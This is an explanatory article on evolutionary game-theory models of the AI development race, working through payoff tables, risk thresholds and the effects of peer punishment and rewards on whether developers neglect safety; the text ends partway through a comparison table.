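# Punishing unsafe developers and rewarding safe ones in evolutionary models of the AI race

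## The race game and the risk levels at which it goes wrong

Evolutionary models of the AI race describe a population of AI developers who compete to reach a technological goal first and can move faster by neglecting safety. The models use evolutionary game theory, a branch of mathematics that began in biology and now applies to any population whose members copy successful behaviour. Developers compare earnings, and those who earn less tend to copy those who earn more, rather than working out an optimal plan. The modeller then computes which behaviour becomes common in the long run.

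Researchers use these models to ask whether punishing unsafe developers or rewarding safe ones makes the population safer, and what it costs. The answer depends a good deal on how likely a disaster is, for reasons that already appear in the race without punishments or rewards. The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts modelled that race in *To regulate or not* (2019), because data on how developers trade safety for speed hardly exist and the effects of a new technology are hard to predict until many people use it. The 2020 journal version adds that merely believing there is a race can push developers to neglect safety, even if there isn't one.

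### Two developers, one prize

Two developers each have *W* steps to complete. In every round, each chooses to work safely or unsafely. Safe work costs *c* and moves the developer forward one step. Unsafe work costs nothing and moves it forward *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1. A developer that always works unsafely finishes in *W*/*s* rounds, which is about 67 rounds instead of 100 when *W* = 100 and *s* = 1.5.

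Each round, the two developers share an income *b* from the market for intermediate products in proportion to their speed in that round. At the end, the developer who finishes first wins a prize *B*, or the two split it if they finish together.

The disaster risk, p_r, is the probability that a developer who was unsafe in every round, and who wins or ties the race, loses everything it earned. The risk is proportional to the share of rounds in which the developer was unsafe, so one that cut corners in half the rounds runs half the risk. A developer who loses the race runs none. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), in which language models play a version of the game, states explicitly that a company that finishes behind keeps its round income however recklessly it worked.

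The published examples mostly use *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5. The table below shows the resulting one-round payoffs for the developer named at the left of each row.

| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | b/2 − c = 1 | b/(s+1) − c = 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | sb/(s+1) = 2.4 | b/2 = 2 |

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) gave human players these same four payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Within a single round, a developer earns more by working unsafely whatever its rival does. This resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard game in which each player gains by betraying the other. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma two betrayers end up worse off than two cooperators, whereas here two unsafe developers earn 2 each and two safe ones earn 1 each. Mutual recklessness harms the developers only at the end, through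 the disaster.

The 2019 version also includes a probability that somebody discovers the unsafe work in a given round, in which case the developer loses that round's income. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) left this out of the main analysis because the prize in the races it covers is so large that losing a round's income makes little difference to a developer. Only speed and the disaster risk matter in those races, so the paper's punishments and rewards act on speed.

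### What a whole race pays

The simplest population contains always-safe developers (AS), who take precautions in every round, and always-unsafe developers (AU), who never do. The second table shows their average earnings per round of a race with *W* = 100 and *B* = 10,000.

| | Against AS | Against AU |
|---|---|---|
| **AS** | B/(2W) + b/2 − c = 51 | b/(s+1) − c = 0.6 |
| **AU** | (1 − p_r)(sB/W + sb/(s+1)) = 152.4(1 − p_r) | (1 − p_r)(sB/(2W) + b/2) = 77(1 − p_r) |

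Two AS developers finish together after 100 rounds and get 5,000 each, or 50 per round, in addition to the 1 that each earns per round. An AU developer racing an AS developer wins the whole 10,000 in two-thirds of the time, or 150 per round, while the AS developer gets only the 0.6. Two AU developers also split the prize, but they finish sooner, so each gets 75 per round. The factor (1 − p_r) is the probability that an unsafe winner keeps what it earned.

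The prize dwarfs everything else in this table: *B*/*W* is 100, twenty-five times the round income. Han and his co-authors call this the early regime. "Short race" is a handier name, as long as one remembers that what makes a race short is the size of *B*/*W* relative to *b*. (In long races, where round income outweighs the prize, the dilemma can run the other way.)

### How imitation works

Suppose a population of *Z* developers, 100 in most of the examples, any of whom may meet any other in a race. Let *k* of them follow strategy A and the rest strategy B, and write π_AB for what an A developer earns against a B developer. The average A developer then earns

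Π_A(k) = [(k − 1)π_AA + (Z − k)π_AB] / (Z − 1),

with *k* − 1 in the first term because no developer races against itself. The formula for B has the same form.

From time to time a developer compares its earnings, f_own, with those of another, f_other, and adopts the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_other − f_own))).

This is the Fermi rule, which modellers borrowed from statistical physics. The intensity of selection, β, sets how closely imitation follows earnings. At β = 0, a developer copies the other with probability 0.5, whatever either earns. If the other earns 10 more per round, the probability is 0.525 at β = 0.01 and 0.73 at β = 0.1, and the papers use both values. Because imitation is noisy, a strategy that earns less sometimes spreads.

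Copying alone would sooner or later leave everyone with the same strategy and nothing further to copy. The models therefore let a developer occasionally try another strategy at random. Biologists call this mutation, and the papers assume that it is rare: before the next experiment comes along, the last one has either died out or conquered the population. At most two strategies are then present at once, and one can ask of a single newcomer playing A among B developers how likely it is to take over. That is its fixation probability,

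ρ = 1 / (1 + Σ_{i=1}^{Z−1} Π_{j=1}^{i} T⁻(j)/T⁺(j)),

where T⁺(j) and T⁻(j) are the chances that the number of A developers rises or falls by one when it stands at *j* (the large Π here means a product). Under the Fermi rule the ratio T⁻(j)/T⁺(j) reduces to e^(−β(Π_A(j) − Π_B(j))). The newcomer's prospects thus depend on the gap in earnings at every stage of the journey, from one A developer to *Z* − 1 of them. With β = 0 the formula gives 1/*Z*, pure luck.

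The fixation probabilities for every pair of strategies determine how the population moves from one uniform state to another. The stationary distribution is the share of time the population spends in each state in the long run. In these papers, the "frequency of AU" is the long-run share of time spent in the state where everyone plays AU.

For two strategies there is a shortcut. Divide the probability that A takes over a B population by the probability that B takes over an A population. Nearly everything cancels, and what remains is e raised to β times the sum of all the gaps Π_A(j) − Π_B(j) along the way. In a large population that sum is positive exactly when

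π_AA + π_AB > π_BA + π_BB.

Strategy A is then risk-dominant, meaning that it earns more than B against an even mix of the two. It also invades B more easily than B invades it. The size of β affects how lopsided the outcome is, but not which strategy wins.

### The two thresholds

Two questions now have separate answers. When does safe work pay the group more, and when does imitation lead there?

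A population of AS developers earns more than a population of AU developers when

B/(2W) + b/2 − c > (1 − p_r)(sB/(2W) + b/2).

In a short race the terms in *b* and *c* are negligible. Dropping them and cancelling B/(2W) leaves 1 > (1 − p_r)s, or

**p_r > 1 − 1/s.**

For the second question, put AS and AU into the risk-dominance test and again keep only the prize:

B/(2W) > (1 − p_r)(sB/W + sB/(2W)) = (1 − p_r) · 3sB/(2W),

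which gives

**p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).**

The 3 is the number of half-prizes an unsafe developer collects against an even mix of rivals, two against a safe rival and one against an unsafe rival. A safe developer collects one half-prize against a safe rival and none against an unsafe one.

With *s* = 1.5, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. The full table, which keeps the small terms, gives nearly the same values, 1 − 51/77 = 0.338 for the first and 1 − 51.6/229.4 = 0.775 for the second. The thresholds divide p_r into three ranges, which Han and colleagues call the compliance zone, the dilemma zone and the innovation zone.

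| Disaster risk | All safe earn | All unsafe earn | Safe against an even mix (sum) | Unsafe against an even mix (sum) | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 51 | 61.6 | 51.6 | 183.5 | Innovation |
| 0.6 | 51 | 30.8 | 51.6 | 91.8 | Dilemma |
| 0.9 | 51 | 7.7 | 51.6 | 22.9 | Compliance |

At a risk of 0.9, safe work is better for the group and imitation favours it. At 0.2, unsafe work is better for the developers as a group, even though the winners lose everything in one race in five, and imitation favours that too. Imitation favours what is worse for the group only at intermediate risks. At 0.6, for example, a population that drifts into unsafe work loses about 20 of the 51 it could earn per round. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation is useful only in the dilemma zone, because it would change nothing in the compliance zone and could do damage in the innovation zone.

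The switch at the upper threshold is fairly abrupt. By the formulas above, a population of 100 with β = 0.01 spends 96 per cent of its time in unsafe work when p_r is 0.75 and 8 per cent when it is 0.80.

These percentages don't show how the population gets from one state to the other. Below a risk of about 0.67, unsafe work earns more in nearly any mix of developers. Above that, which earns more depends on what the other developers are doing. At 0.7, safe work earns more only once about four in five developers are safe. Even at 0.9, well inside the compliance zone, a lone safe developer earns 0.6 while the unsafe ones earn nearly 8, and safe work has to spread by chance to about a sixth of the population before it earns more. The claim that imitation selects safe work is therefore about the very long run, with many random trials. If a population starts unsafe and its developers closely follow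 earnings when choosing whom to copy, it could stay unsafe for a long time, even at risk levels where the stationary distribution is almost entirely safe.

### Why copying the rival does not help

One possible remedy comes from the literature on repeated games. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move can do very well. Two such players cooperate in every round. A player who always defects exploits a copier only in the first round, and both defect from then on. If the game lasts long enough, the defector loses more from the missed cooperation than it gained in that first round.

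Han and colleagues put this strategy into the race. Their conditionally safe developer works safely in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move. Against an AU developer, it switches to unsafe work from round two and then moves just as fast. But it stays half a step behind after the first round, so the rival takes the entire prize. With the standard numbers, switching raises the conditionally safe developer's income from 0.6 a round to about 2, with 150 a round at stake. The AU developer loses almost nothing from the retaliation, because both sides earn well when both work unsafely.

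The copier is risk-dominant over AU above an exact threshold of 0.769, compared with 0.775 for a developer who never retaliates. Both thresholds approach 1 − 1/(3s) as the prize grows. Han and colleagues repeat the calculation in their 2021 paper and give it as their reason for studying incentives.

The 2026 experiment, in which races lasted only nine rounds on average, contains a compatible result. In the small evolutionary model that Fernández Domingos and Han fitted to it, copiers who begin safely are the only equilibrium when the maximum risk is 0.9. At 0.6, the successful copiers begin unsafely, and when two of them meet they behave exactly like a pair of AU developers. Reciprocity keeps safe developers safe at high risk but does not resolve the dilemma.

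### What the zones rest on

Later results about sanctions and rewards inherit several assumptions from this game, and they do not all carry the same weight.

The model assumes that a disaster ruins only the unsafe developer, but this assumption matters little in short races. The 2019 paper also analyses the case in which the safe rival loses some or all of its earnings, and the two thresholds stay the same. This is because a safe developer that has lost the race has only its earnings of 0.6 a round to lose. No entry in the table includes harm to people outside the race.

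In these papers, "welfare" means the average payoff of the developers. The innovation zone is the range of risk in which unsafe work raises that average. The model doesn't include payoffs for users or the public, so it can't show whether they would consider unsafe work in this zone desirable.

The measure is also earnings per round, not total earnings. Two unsafe developers share the same *B* as two safe ones, but they come out ahead at low risk because they collect it in fewer rounds. Measuring earnings this way makes sense if developers go on to further races, and less sense if this is the only race. If total earnings over a single race are counted instead, with the same numbers, safe development earns the group more at any risk above roughly 0.007. The innovation zone nearly vanishes, and the dilemma zone runs from roughly 0.007 to about 0.66. Claims that enforcement at low risk does damage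 therefore depend on the assumption that finishing early is valuable in itself.

Adding competitors always widens the dilemma zone. With *N* developers in each race, the lower threshold stays at 1 − 1/*s*, while the upper one becomes 1 − 1/(*N*·H_N·*s*), where H_N is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*. For two developers *N*·H_N is 3, as before. For five it is about 11.4, so at *s* = 1.5 the dilemma zone runs from 0.33 to 0.94. With more developers in the race, it is more likely that at least one of them cuts corners and takes the prize.

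The results also depend on who competes with whom. In the basic model, any developer may meet any other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings*, simulated the race on a square grid, where each developer competes only with its neighbours, and found the zones nearly unchanged. They then tried networks in which a few developers have very many connections and most have few. In these networks, unsafe work declined across almost the whole range of risk and speed, and the dilemma zone in short races shrank but did not disappear. Real industries look more like these uneven networks than the grid, so the basic thresholds probably overstate the problem somewhat, although the two-player version understates it in another respect.

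### Does the winner really take everything?

The model's assumption about the prize has drawn the most direct criticism. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, a review that shares two authors with the original model, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) object that existing models concentrate on winner-takes-all contests and arms races. AI may well support several solutions side by side. Open and proprietary language models already coexist, with different specialities, prices and deployment methods. Development also doesn't have to be a race if institutions favour cooperation, and they mention shared safety benchmarks, joint adversarial testing and the Windfall Clause, a proposal for distributing extraordinary AI profits widely.

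How much hangs on this can be read off the averaged table. Suppose that an unsafe winner takes a fraction θ of the prize from a safe rival, who receives the remainder when the race ends. Two developers of the same kind still split it evenly, so the lower threshold does not move. The upper one becomes

p_r > 1 − [1/2 + (1 − θ)s] / [s(θ + 1/2)].

At θ = 1 this reduces to the earlier threshold, 1 − 1/(3*s*). If the winner takes 80 per cent, the threshold at *s* = 1.5 drops from 0.78 to 0.59. If the two developers divide the prize in proportion to their speed, 60 to 40, it drops to 0.33, which equals the lower threshold, so the dilemma zone disappears. (A narrow zone remains, up to about 0.45, if the safe developer must finish its own 100 rounds before collecting its share.) The objection therefore concerns the mechanism that produces the dilemma, not just the model's realism.

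One reply is that AI development often shows winner-takes-*most* dynamics, as the review itself observes. That is closer to the 80 per cent case than the 60 per cent one, and in that case a dilemma zone remains. Members of the original team also wrote in The Conversation that there are in practice hundreds of AI races, towards objectives as different as digital marketing and military hardware. If so, coexistence across the industry is no evidence against a decisive prize within one domain. This second reply seems weaker, because the review's example is of open and proprietary models that compete for much the same customers, and races elsewhere are little evidence of how those customers divide.

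The model is therefore well suited to contests in which whoever finishes first wins most of the prize, such as races for a patent or the first vaccine, which its creators mention as applications. For a market that rivals share roughly according to their speed, the model predicts little or no dilemma, and punishments or rewards would add little because imitation would already have largely solved the problem.

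## How safe developers can punish unsafe rivals

Han and colleagues let safe developers punish unsafe rivals by slowing them down, though this also slows the safe developers. They use this sanction because, in a short race, a punishment has to change who finishes first or how long the winner takes. Copying an unsafe rival doesn't deter it, since the rival still finishes first and takes the whole prize.

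### What a peer punisher does

The peer punisher (PS) works safely in every round and bears the same cost *c* as an AS developer. If its rival worked unsafely in the previous round, the punisher also reduces the rival's speed from *s* to *s* − s_β, where s_β is the speed effect. This lowers the punisher's own speed from 1 to 1 − s_α, where s_α is the speed cost.

The punisher has to see an unsafe move before it reacts, so both developers run the first round at normal speed. From the second round until the race ends, an AU developer moves at a constant reduced speed. If that speed is zero, the developer makes no progress, and if it is negative, the punishment destroys work the developer has already done. In both cases the developer also earns no round income.

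The paper's real-world examples of punishment are reporting misconduct to the authorities or the media, and refusing to share or collaborate with companies that don't follow the same principles. It doesn't estimate how much these actions would slow a rival, and some of the values below assume a large effect. With *s* = 1.5, for example, a speed effect of 1 removes two-thirds of the rival's speed. Bad publicity would rarely slow a company that much, though losing an important partner might.

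Some of the assumptions favour the punisher, which notices every unsafe move, never mistakes a safe developer for an unsafe one, and never faces retaliation. Han and colleagues acknowledge that developers might also slow competitors for bad reasons, for instance by cyber-attack, but analyse only safe developers responding to unsafe work. If AU developers could slow their safe rivals too, punishers would lose at least part of the advantage derived below.

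An always-unsafe (AU) developer never switches to safe development during a race, and slowing it down doesn't reduce its disaster risk, because it is still unsafe in every round. Punishment therefore makes the population safer only by changing which strategies developers imitate.

### When both sides lose the same speed

The algebra is simplest when punishment slows the punisher and its target by the same amount, σ, so that s_α = s_β = σ. Two punishers never punish each other, so with the standard numbers they each earn 51 per round, the same as two AS developers.

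Suppose first that σ is at least *s*. The AU developer then stops or goes backwards, and so does the punisher, which was slower to begin with. Neither ever finishes. Over an endless race the punisher averages −*c* per round, because it still pays for safety, and the AU developer averages 0. Putting these values into the risk-dominance test gives

B/(2W) + b/2 − 2c > (1 − p_r)(sB/(2W) + b/2).

With a large prize, this reduces to p_r > 1 − 1/*s*, which is the lower edge of the dilemma zone. Punishers are therefore risk-dominant over AU throughout the zone, apart from a sliver at the bottom that comes from the small terms. (With the standard numbers the exact threshold is 0.35, and the zone begins at 0.34.)

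The two conditions coincide because a stalemate removes the two half-prizes that an AU developer normally takes from a safe rival. This leaves a comparison between two safe developers sharing a prize and two unsafe developers sharing a prize, which is the same comparison that determines which behaviour gives the group a higher payoff.

Now suppose that σ is smaller than *s*. The AU developer covers *s* steps in the first round and the remaining *W* − *s* steps at speed *s* − σ. The race therefore lasts

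r = 1 + (W − s)/(s − σ) = (W − σ)/(s − σ)

rounds. The AU developer still wins, because the punisher moves at only 1 − σ. But it now collects the prize over *r* rounds, so it earns about (1 − p_r)*B*/*r* per round against a punisher. Keeping only the prize terms, punishers are risk-dominant when

B/(2W) > (1 − p_r)(sB/(2W) + B/r).

Multiplying both sides by 2*W*/*B* and rearranging gives

**p_r > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r).**

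When σ = 0, there is no punishment, so *r* equals *W*/*s* and the threshold is 1 − 1/(3*s*), as expected for an ordinary AS developer. As σ approaches *s*, the race becomes endless, so 2*W*/*r* goes to zero and the threshold falls to 1 − 1/*s*, as expected for the stalemate.

The paper states that the condition is easier to meet when *r* is smaller, but this is a slip, because a larger *r* lowers the threshold in the formula. The advice that follows is still correct. A larger reduction in speed makes the race longer, so the strongest punishment improves safety the most.

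When *W* is large, *r* is close to *W*/(*s* − σ), and the condition takes a form that is easier to use:

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s − 2σ).

If *s* = 1.5 and punishment cuts that speed by three-quarters (σ = 1.125), the AU developer slows to 0.375 steps per round and needs about 264 rounds instead of 67. Its income from the prize, before allowing for disasters, drops from 150 to 38 per round. The threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.56, so this punishment makes safe developers risk-dominant in roughly the upper half of the dilemma zone. Including round income raises the threshold slightly, to 0.58, because a punisher that has stopped leaves the whole market to its rival.

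The table applies the same steps to several punishments. The thresholds keep only the prize terms.

| Speed cost s_α | Speed effect s_β | Punisher's speed | AU developer's speed | Who finishes first | PS risk-dominant over AU when p_r exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | AU, after 67 rounds | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | AU, after about 100 rounds | 0.72 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | AU, after 198 rounds | 0.60 |
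| 1.125 | 1.125 | −0.125 | 0.375 | AU, after 264 rounds | 0.56 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | Nobody | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | PS, after 142 rounds | No minimum |

### Delay only hurts if earnings count per round

In the second to fourth rows of the table, the unsafe developer still wins the entire prize, with the same chance of losing it in a disaster, but it waits longer. The delay counts as a punishment because the model measures earnings per round, so a prize that takes four times as long to win is worth a quarter as much.

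If developers cared about total earnings from a single race, a delay would backfire slightly. With σ = 1.125, the AU developer collects round income for nearly 200 more rounds while the punisher keeps paying for safety. The threshold for risk dominance then rises from about 0.66 without punishment to about 0.70 with it.

A sanction that only delays a win is weak against a company betting everything on one decisive breakthrough, because such a company may not care when the breakthrough comes as long as it gets there first.

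### When the punisher wins the race

The last row of the table comes from a second paper, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), which mainly studies pledges to work safely but also simulates punishment without pledges for comparison. In its example of strong punishment that slows the punisher relatively little, the punisher's speed falls by 0.3 and the punished developer's speed falls by 1.

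The punisher now moves at 0.7 and the AU developer at 0.5, so the punisher soon makes up the AU developer's half-step lead from the first round. The punisher needs 1 + 99/0.7, or about 142 rounds, and the AU developer would need 198, so the punisher wins the whole prize, worth about 70 per round. It also gets 0.7/1.2 of the market income, which leaves about 1.3 per round after paying for safety. In total, the punisher earns about 71.5 per round and the AU developer about 1.7.

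This is more than two safe developers earn against each other, since they have to split the prize. The risk-dominance test for the punisher is now

51 + 71.5 > 1.7 + 77(1 − p_r).

The left side is 122.5 and the right side is at most 78.7, so punishers are risk-dominant over AU even when the disaster risk is zero. This holds in the innovation zone too, where the punishers' success lowers the developers' average earnings.

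A punisher also has an easier start than a safe developer in the basic model, who earns 0.6 per round among unsafe rivals. A lone punisher earns 71.5 among AU developers, who earn 77(1 − p_r) against each other, where p_r is the disaster risk. When p_r is above about 0.07, the first punisher earns more than the AU developers around it, so punishment can spread without relying on chance.

The advantage appears very suddenly. Apart from the small first-round lead, the punisher wins when 1 − s_α is greater than *s* − s_β, or equivalently when

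s_β − s_α > s − 1.

With *s* = 1.5, the punishment must slow the AU developer by at least 0.5 more than it slows the punisher. If it slows the punisher by 0.3 and the AU developer by 0.80, the two move equally fast after the first round and the AU developer wins by half a step. Punishers are then risk-dominant only above a risk of about 0.65. If it slows the AU developer by 0.81 instead, punishers win narrowly and are risk-dominant at every level of risk. Real sanctions are unlikely to have such a sharp threshold. It arises because the model gives the entire prize to whoever finishes first, and it would be less sharp if a close second place were worth something.

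Overtaking doesn't depend on how one measures earnings, however. A rival that loses the prize altogether is worse off per round and in total.

### How much unsafe work remains

Risk dominance compares only two strategies at a time, so Han and colleagues also computed the stationary distribution with AS, AU and PS all available, for a population of 100 with β = 0.01. In their main example, the speed cost and the speed effect are both 1. The table gives the long-run share of time the population spends in each uniform state.

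| Disaster risk | Zone | AU | AS | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Innovation | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.75 | Dilemma | 34% | 31% | 35% |
| 0.9 | Compliance | 0% | 50% | 50% |

This punishment leaves the share of unsafe work unchanged at 0.25 and 0.9. At 0.75, it reduces the share from more than 90 per cent without punishers to 34 per cent with them.

Unsafe work doesn't disappear at 0.75, although punishers are clearly risk-dominant over AU there. AU developers can't easily take over a population of punishers, but AS and PS developers earn the same when no AU developers are present, so a population of punishers can drift by chance into one of safe developers who don't punish. AU developers can then return. The population therefore cycles from AS to AU to PS and back to AS.

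The cycle produces this result because its steps have different fixation probabilities. With the payoffs used here, a single AU newcomer takes over an AS population with probability 0.0019, and a single punisher takes over an AU population with probability 0.0008. AS and PS replace each other with probability 0.01, which is what chance alone gives in a population of 100. Balancing the flows gives an AU share of about 49 per cent, compared with the published 34 per cent. The paper's general payoff formulas also allow for the discovery of unsafe work, which may explain part of the gap. The exact percentage is therefore less reliable than the direction of the change.

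Han and colleagues also separately varied how much punishment slows the punisher and how much it slows the unsafe rival. Safe work remained dominant under punishment in the compliance zone. In the dilemma zone, punishment reduced unsafe work most when it slowed the punisher a little and the rival a lot. Such punishments also reduced unsafe work in the innovation zone, as one would expect once the punisher can win the race.

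The two kinds of punishment differ most at the lower risks in the dilemma zone. At a risk of 0.6, the formulas above with β = 0.01 give an AU share of over 99 per cent when punishment reduces the speed of both the punisher and the target by 1. If the punisher loses only 0.3, the share is between 2 and 3 per cent. Punishment that slows both by 1 works only near the highest risks in the zone, where safe developers nearly prevail without it.

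### Stronger imitation can undo the benefit

In these results, earnings only weakly influence whom developers copy. Han and colleagues report that their observations also hold at β = 0.1, where developers are considerably more likely to copy whoever earns more. But one of their examples fits this claim poorly. With a speed cost of 1.5, a speed effect of 3 and a disaster risk of 0.75, the AU share is 26 per cent at β = 0.01 and 72 per cent at β = 0.1.

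This punishment ends in a stalemate, which leaves the first punishers worse off. Among AU developers, a lone punisher earns −1 per round while the others earn about 19. Punishers earn more than the others only once they make up about 29 of the 100 developers. Until then, they can spread only by chance. This happens occasionally at β = 0.01, but at β = 0.1 a single punisher has less than one chance in ten trillion of taking over.

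At this level of risk, AU developers face a similar but lower obstacle to invading an AS population. The first AU developer earns 38, while the safe developers around it earn 51. As imitation becomes more sensitive to earnings, the higher obstacle grows faster than the lower one, and the population spends more time unsafe.

If most developers already work unsafely, safe developers who accept a loss to punish unsafe rivals won't change that by appearing one at a time. Enough of them would have to start at the same time for punishing to be advantageous.

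The paper on pledges uses still stronger selection, β = 1. Han and colleagues find that, without pledges, safe work is rare in a large part of the dilemma zone when punishment slows both the punisher and its target by 1. Safe work is much more common there when punishment slows the punisher only a little and the target a lot. They also describe safe work as dominant at a risk of 0.75 when they vary the two speeds, with or without pledges. This is hard to reconcile with the 72 per cent above.

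The case for punishment that slows the punisher a little and its target a lot doesn't depend on weak selection in this way. At a risk of 0.6, a lone punisher that loses 0.3 in speed by punishing earns 71.5, while the AU developers around it earn about 31. The more closely developers follow earnings, the more readily they copy the punisher.

### Why inefficient punishment can work here

In ordinary cooperation games, punishment works only if the punisher loses little compared with the person punished. In *Low-cost, high-impact altruistic punishment promotes cooperation cascades in human social networks*, Bond (2019) reanalysed an experiment by Egas and Riedl that tested this with people. Participants in groups of three each had 20 units of money and decided how much to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally. Contributors got back only half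 of each unit they put in, so everyone was tempted to let the others pay.

In four versions of the game, participants could then pay to reduce someone else's earnings. The price was either 1 or 3 units, and the target lost either 1 or 3. Contributions were significantly higher when paying 1 unit removed 3 than in the other versions, including the one where paying 3 removed 3. Participants changed groups after each of the six rounds, so Bond could also trace how contributions spread. When paying 1 unit removed 3, one person's contribution affected people up to three steps away. When punishment removed only 1 unit, a contribution affected only direct partners.

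Punishment in the AI race does not seem to need to be highly cost-efficient. Han and colleagues find that strong punishment can make a population of developers safer even when it is highly inefficient, and they contrast this with social dilemmas, where only highly cost-efficient punishment promotes cooperation. In the table of punishments above, for example, every punishment with equal cost and effect lowers the threshold.

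In a short race, much of the difference disappears if one measures punishment in earnings, which developers compare, rather than in speed. A safe developer facing an AU rival will lose the prize anyway, so the speed it gives up is worth very little. If punishment slows both developers by 1, the safe developer's income against the AU developer falls from 0.6 to about −1 per round, a loss of 1.6. The AU developer's income, before allowing for disasters, falls from 152 to about 54. The punisher therefore removes about 60 units of its rival's income for each unit it loses, a far higher ratio than that of the most effective punishment in Egas and Riedl's experiment.

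For the same reason, the speed a punisher gives up by punishing hardly matters as long as it loses the race. Once it has stopped, going backwards can't reduce its round income any further. The lost speed matters when it determines whether the punisher can overtake its rival.

This depends on the loser getting nothing. Suppose instead that the winner takes 80 per cent of the prize and the loser 20 per cent. An AS developer facing an AU rival then earns 30 per round from its share, and a punisher with a speed cost and effect of 1 earns only about 10, because the race lasts three times as long. The punisher gives up about 20 per round to take about 80 from its rival. That ratio is still favourable, but it is much closer to 3 to 1 than to 60 to 1. In markets where second place is valuable, peer punishment would be more like punishment in ordinary cooperation games, and what the punisher gives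 up would matter more.

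## How safe developers can reward each other

Safe developers can also speed each other up. Han and colleagues study this in the same 2021 paper as punishment, with examples such as support and exchanges of knowledge or staff. Helping slows the helper, just as punishing slows the punisher. Rewards make a population safer only if the receiver gains more speed than the giver loses, and even then they mostly help near the top of the dilemma zone.

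### What a peer rewarder does

The peer rewarder (RS) works safely in every round, at the usual cost *c*. If its rival worked safely in the previous round, the rewarder raises the rival's speed by s_β and lowers its own by s_α. It never rewards an always-unsafe (AU) rival, so against one it behaves exactly like an always-safe (AS) developer.

The table shows average earnings per round with the standard numbers, a speed cost of 1.5 and a speed effect of 3. Han and colleagues use these two values in their example of a successful reward.

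| | Against AS | Against AU | Against RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AS** | B/(2W) + b/2 − c = 51 | b/(s+1) − c = 0.6 | (1 + s_β)B/W + b/2 − c = 401 |
| **AU** | 152.4(1 − p_r) | 77(1 − p_r) | 152.4(1 − p_r) |
| **RS** | b/2 − c = 1 | b/(s+1) − c = 0.6 | (1 + s_β − s_α)B/(2W) + b/2 − c = 126 |

Two rewarders each lose 1.5 in speed and gain 3, so both move at 2.5 steps per round and finish in 40 rounds instead of 100. They still split the prize, but 5,000 over 40 rounds is 125 per round instead of 50. (This entry assumes that 1 + s_β is greater than s_α. Otherwise neither rewarder makes any progress and they earn only the 1.)

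An AS developer that meets a rewarder does better still. It moves at 4 steps per round while the rewarder goes backwards, so it wins the whole prize in 25 rounds and gives nothing in return. AS developers therefore always displace rewarders.

The published table makes two simplifications that have little effect when the prize is this large. It leaves out the first round, before anyone has earned a reward, and it splits the market income evenly between an AS developer and a rewarder, although they move at very different speeds.

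### Why the reward must exceed its cost

Putting RS and AU into the risk-dominance test and keeping only the prize gives

(1 + s_β − s_α)B/(2W) > (1 − p_r)(sB/W + sB/(2W)).

The right side is (1 − p_r) · 3sB/(2W), as it was for AS developers. Cancelling B/(2W) leaves

**p_r > 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s).**

With *s* = 1.5, a speed cost of 1.5 and a speed effect of 3, the threshold is 1 − 2.5/4.5, or 0.44, compared with 0.78 without rewards. Including the small terms raises the threshold with rewards to 0.45.

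Rewarders can't change the 3*s* in this formula, because they treat an AU developer just as an AS developer would, and the AU developer still takes the whole prize. They can only change how much they earn against each other. If the speed cost equals the speed effect, two rewarders gain as much speed as they lose, so they move at speed 1 and the threshold stays at 0.78. If the cost is 1.5 and the effect is 1, they move at half speed and the threshold rises to 0.89.

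Punishment lowers what the AU developer earns against a safe rival, so it can help even when it slows the punisher at least as much as the target.

Rewarders are risk-dominant throughout the dilemma zone only if s_β exceeds s_α by at least 2, whatever the value of *s*. This means that two safe developers who reward each other would have to move at least three times as fast as two who don't.

### How a rare strategy can make the population safer

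When rewarders (RS) are risk-dominant over AU in the dilemma zone, the population tends to cycle from AS to AU to RS and back to AS. Han and colleagues find that rewarders are rare throughout but describe them as a catalyst for safe behaviour.

The fixation probabilities show how this works. At a disaster risk of 0.75, with 100 developers and β = 0.01, the payoffs above give the following chances that a single newcomer takes over:

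| Newcomer | Existing population | Probability of taking over |
|---|---|---|
| AU | AS | 0.0019 |
| AS | AU | 0.00008 |
| RS | AU | 0.0074 |
| AS | RS | 0.94 |

A rewarder is over 90 times as likely as an AS developer to take over an unsafe population. One of the first AS developers to appear then replaces the rewarders, and the population stays safe for a long time because AU developers rarely invade it successfully. In the long run, the population spends about 79 per cent of its time in AS, 20 per cent in AU and less than 1 per cent in RS. Without rewarders, it would spend 96 per cent of its time in AU.

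Rewarders still do badly when they are rare. A lone rewarder has nobody to reward, so it earns 0.6 per round while the AU developers around it earn about 19. Rewarders earn more than AU developers only once there are about 19 rewarders, while AS developers do so only once there are about 60 AS developers.

At β = 0.1, the same calculation gives a long-run share of unsafe work below 0.1 per cent. A single rewarder has only about one chance in 300 million of taking over an unsafe population, but the long-run share is still low because a single AU developer is even less likely to take over a safe one. As with punishment, a fair number of developers would need to start rewarding at the same time to change an industry that already works unsafely.

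### Reward and punishment at each level of risk

The next table compares punishment and reward when both slow the developer using them by the same amount and change the other developer's speed by the same amount. The figures are long-run shares of unsafe work, calculated from the payoff formulas with β = 0.01. The punishment figures are again somewhat higher than the published ones, so small differences between rows don't mean much.

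| Speed cost, speed effect | Incentive | p_r = 0.25 (innovation) | p_r = 0.6 (dilemma) | p_r = 0.75 (dilemma) | p_r = 0.9 (compliance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% | 100% | 96% | 0% |
| 1, 1 | Punishment | 100% | over 99% | 49% | 0% |
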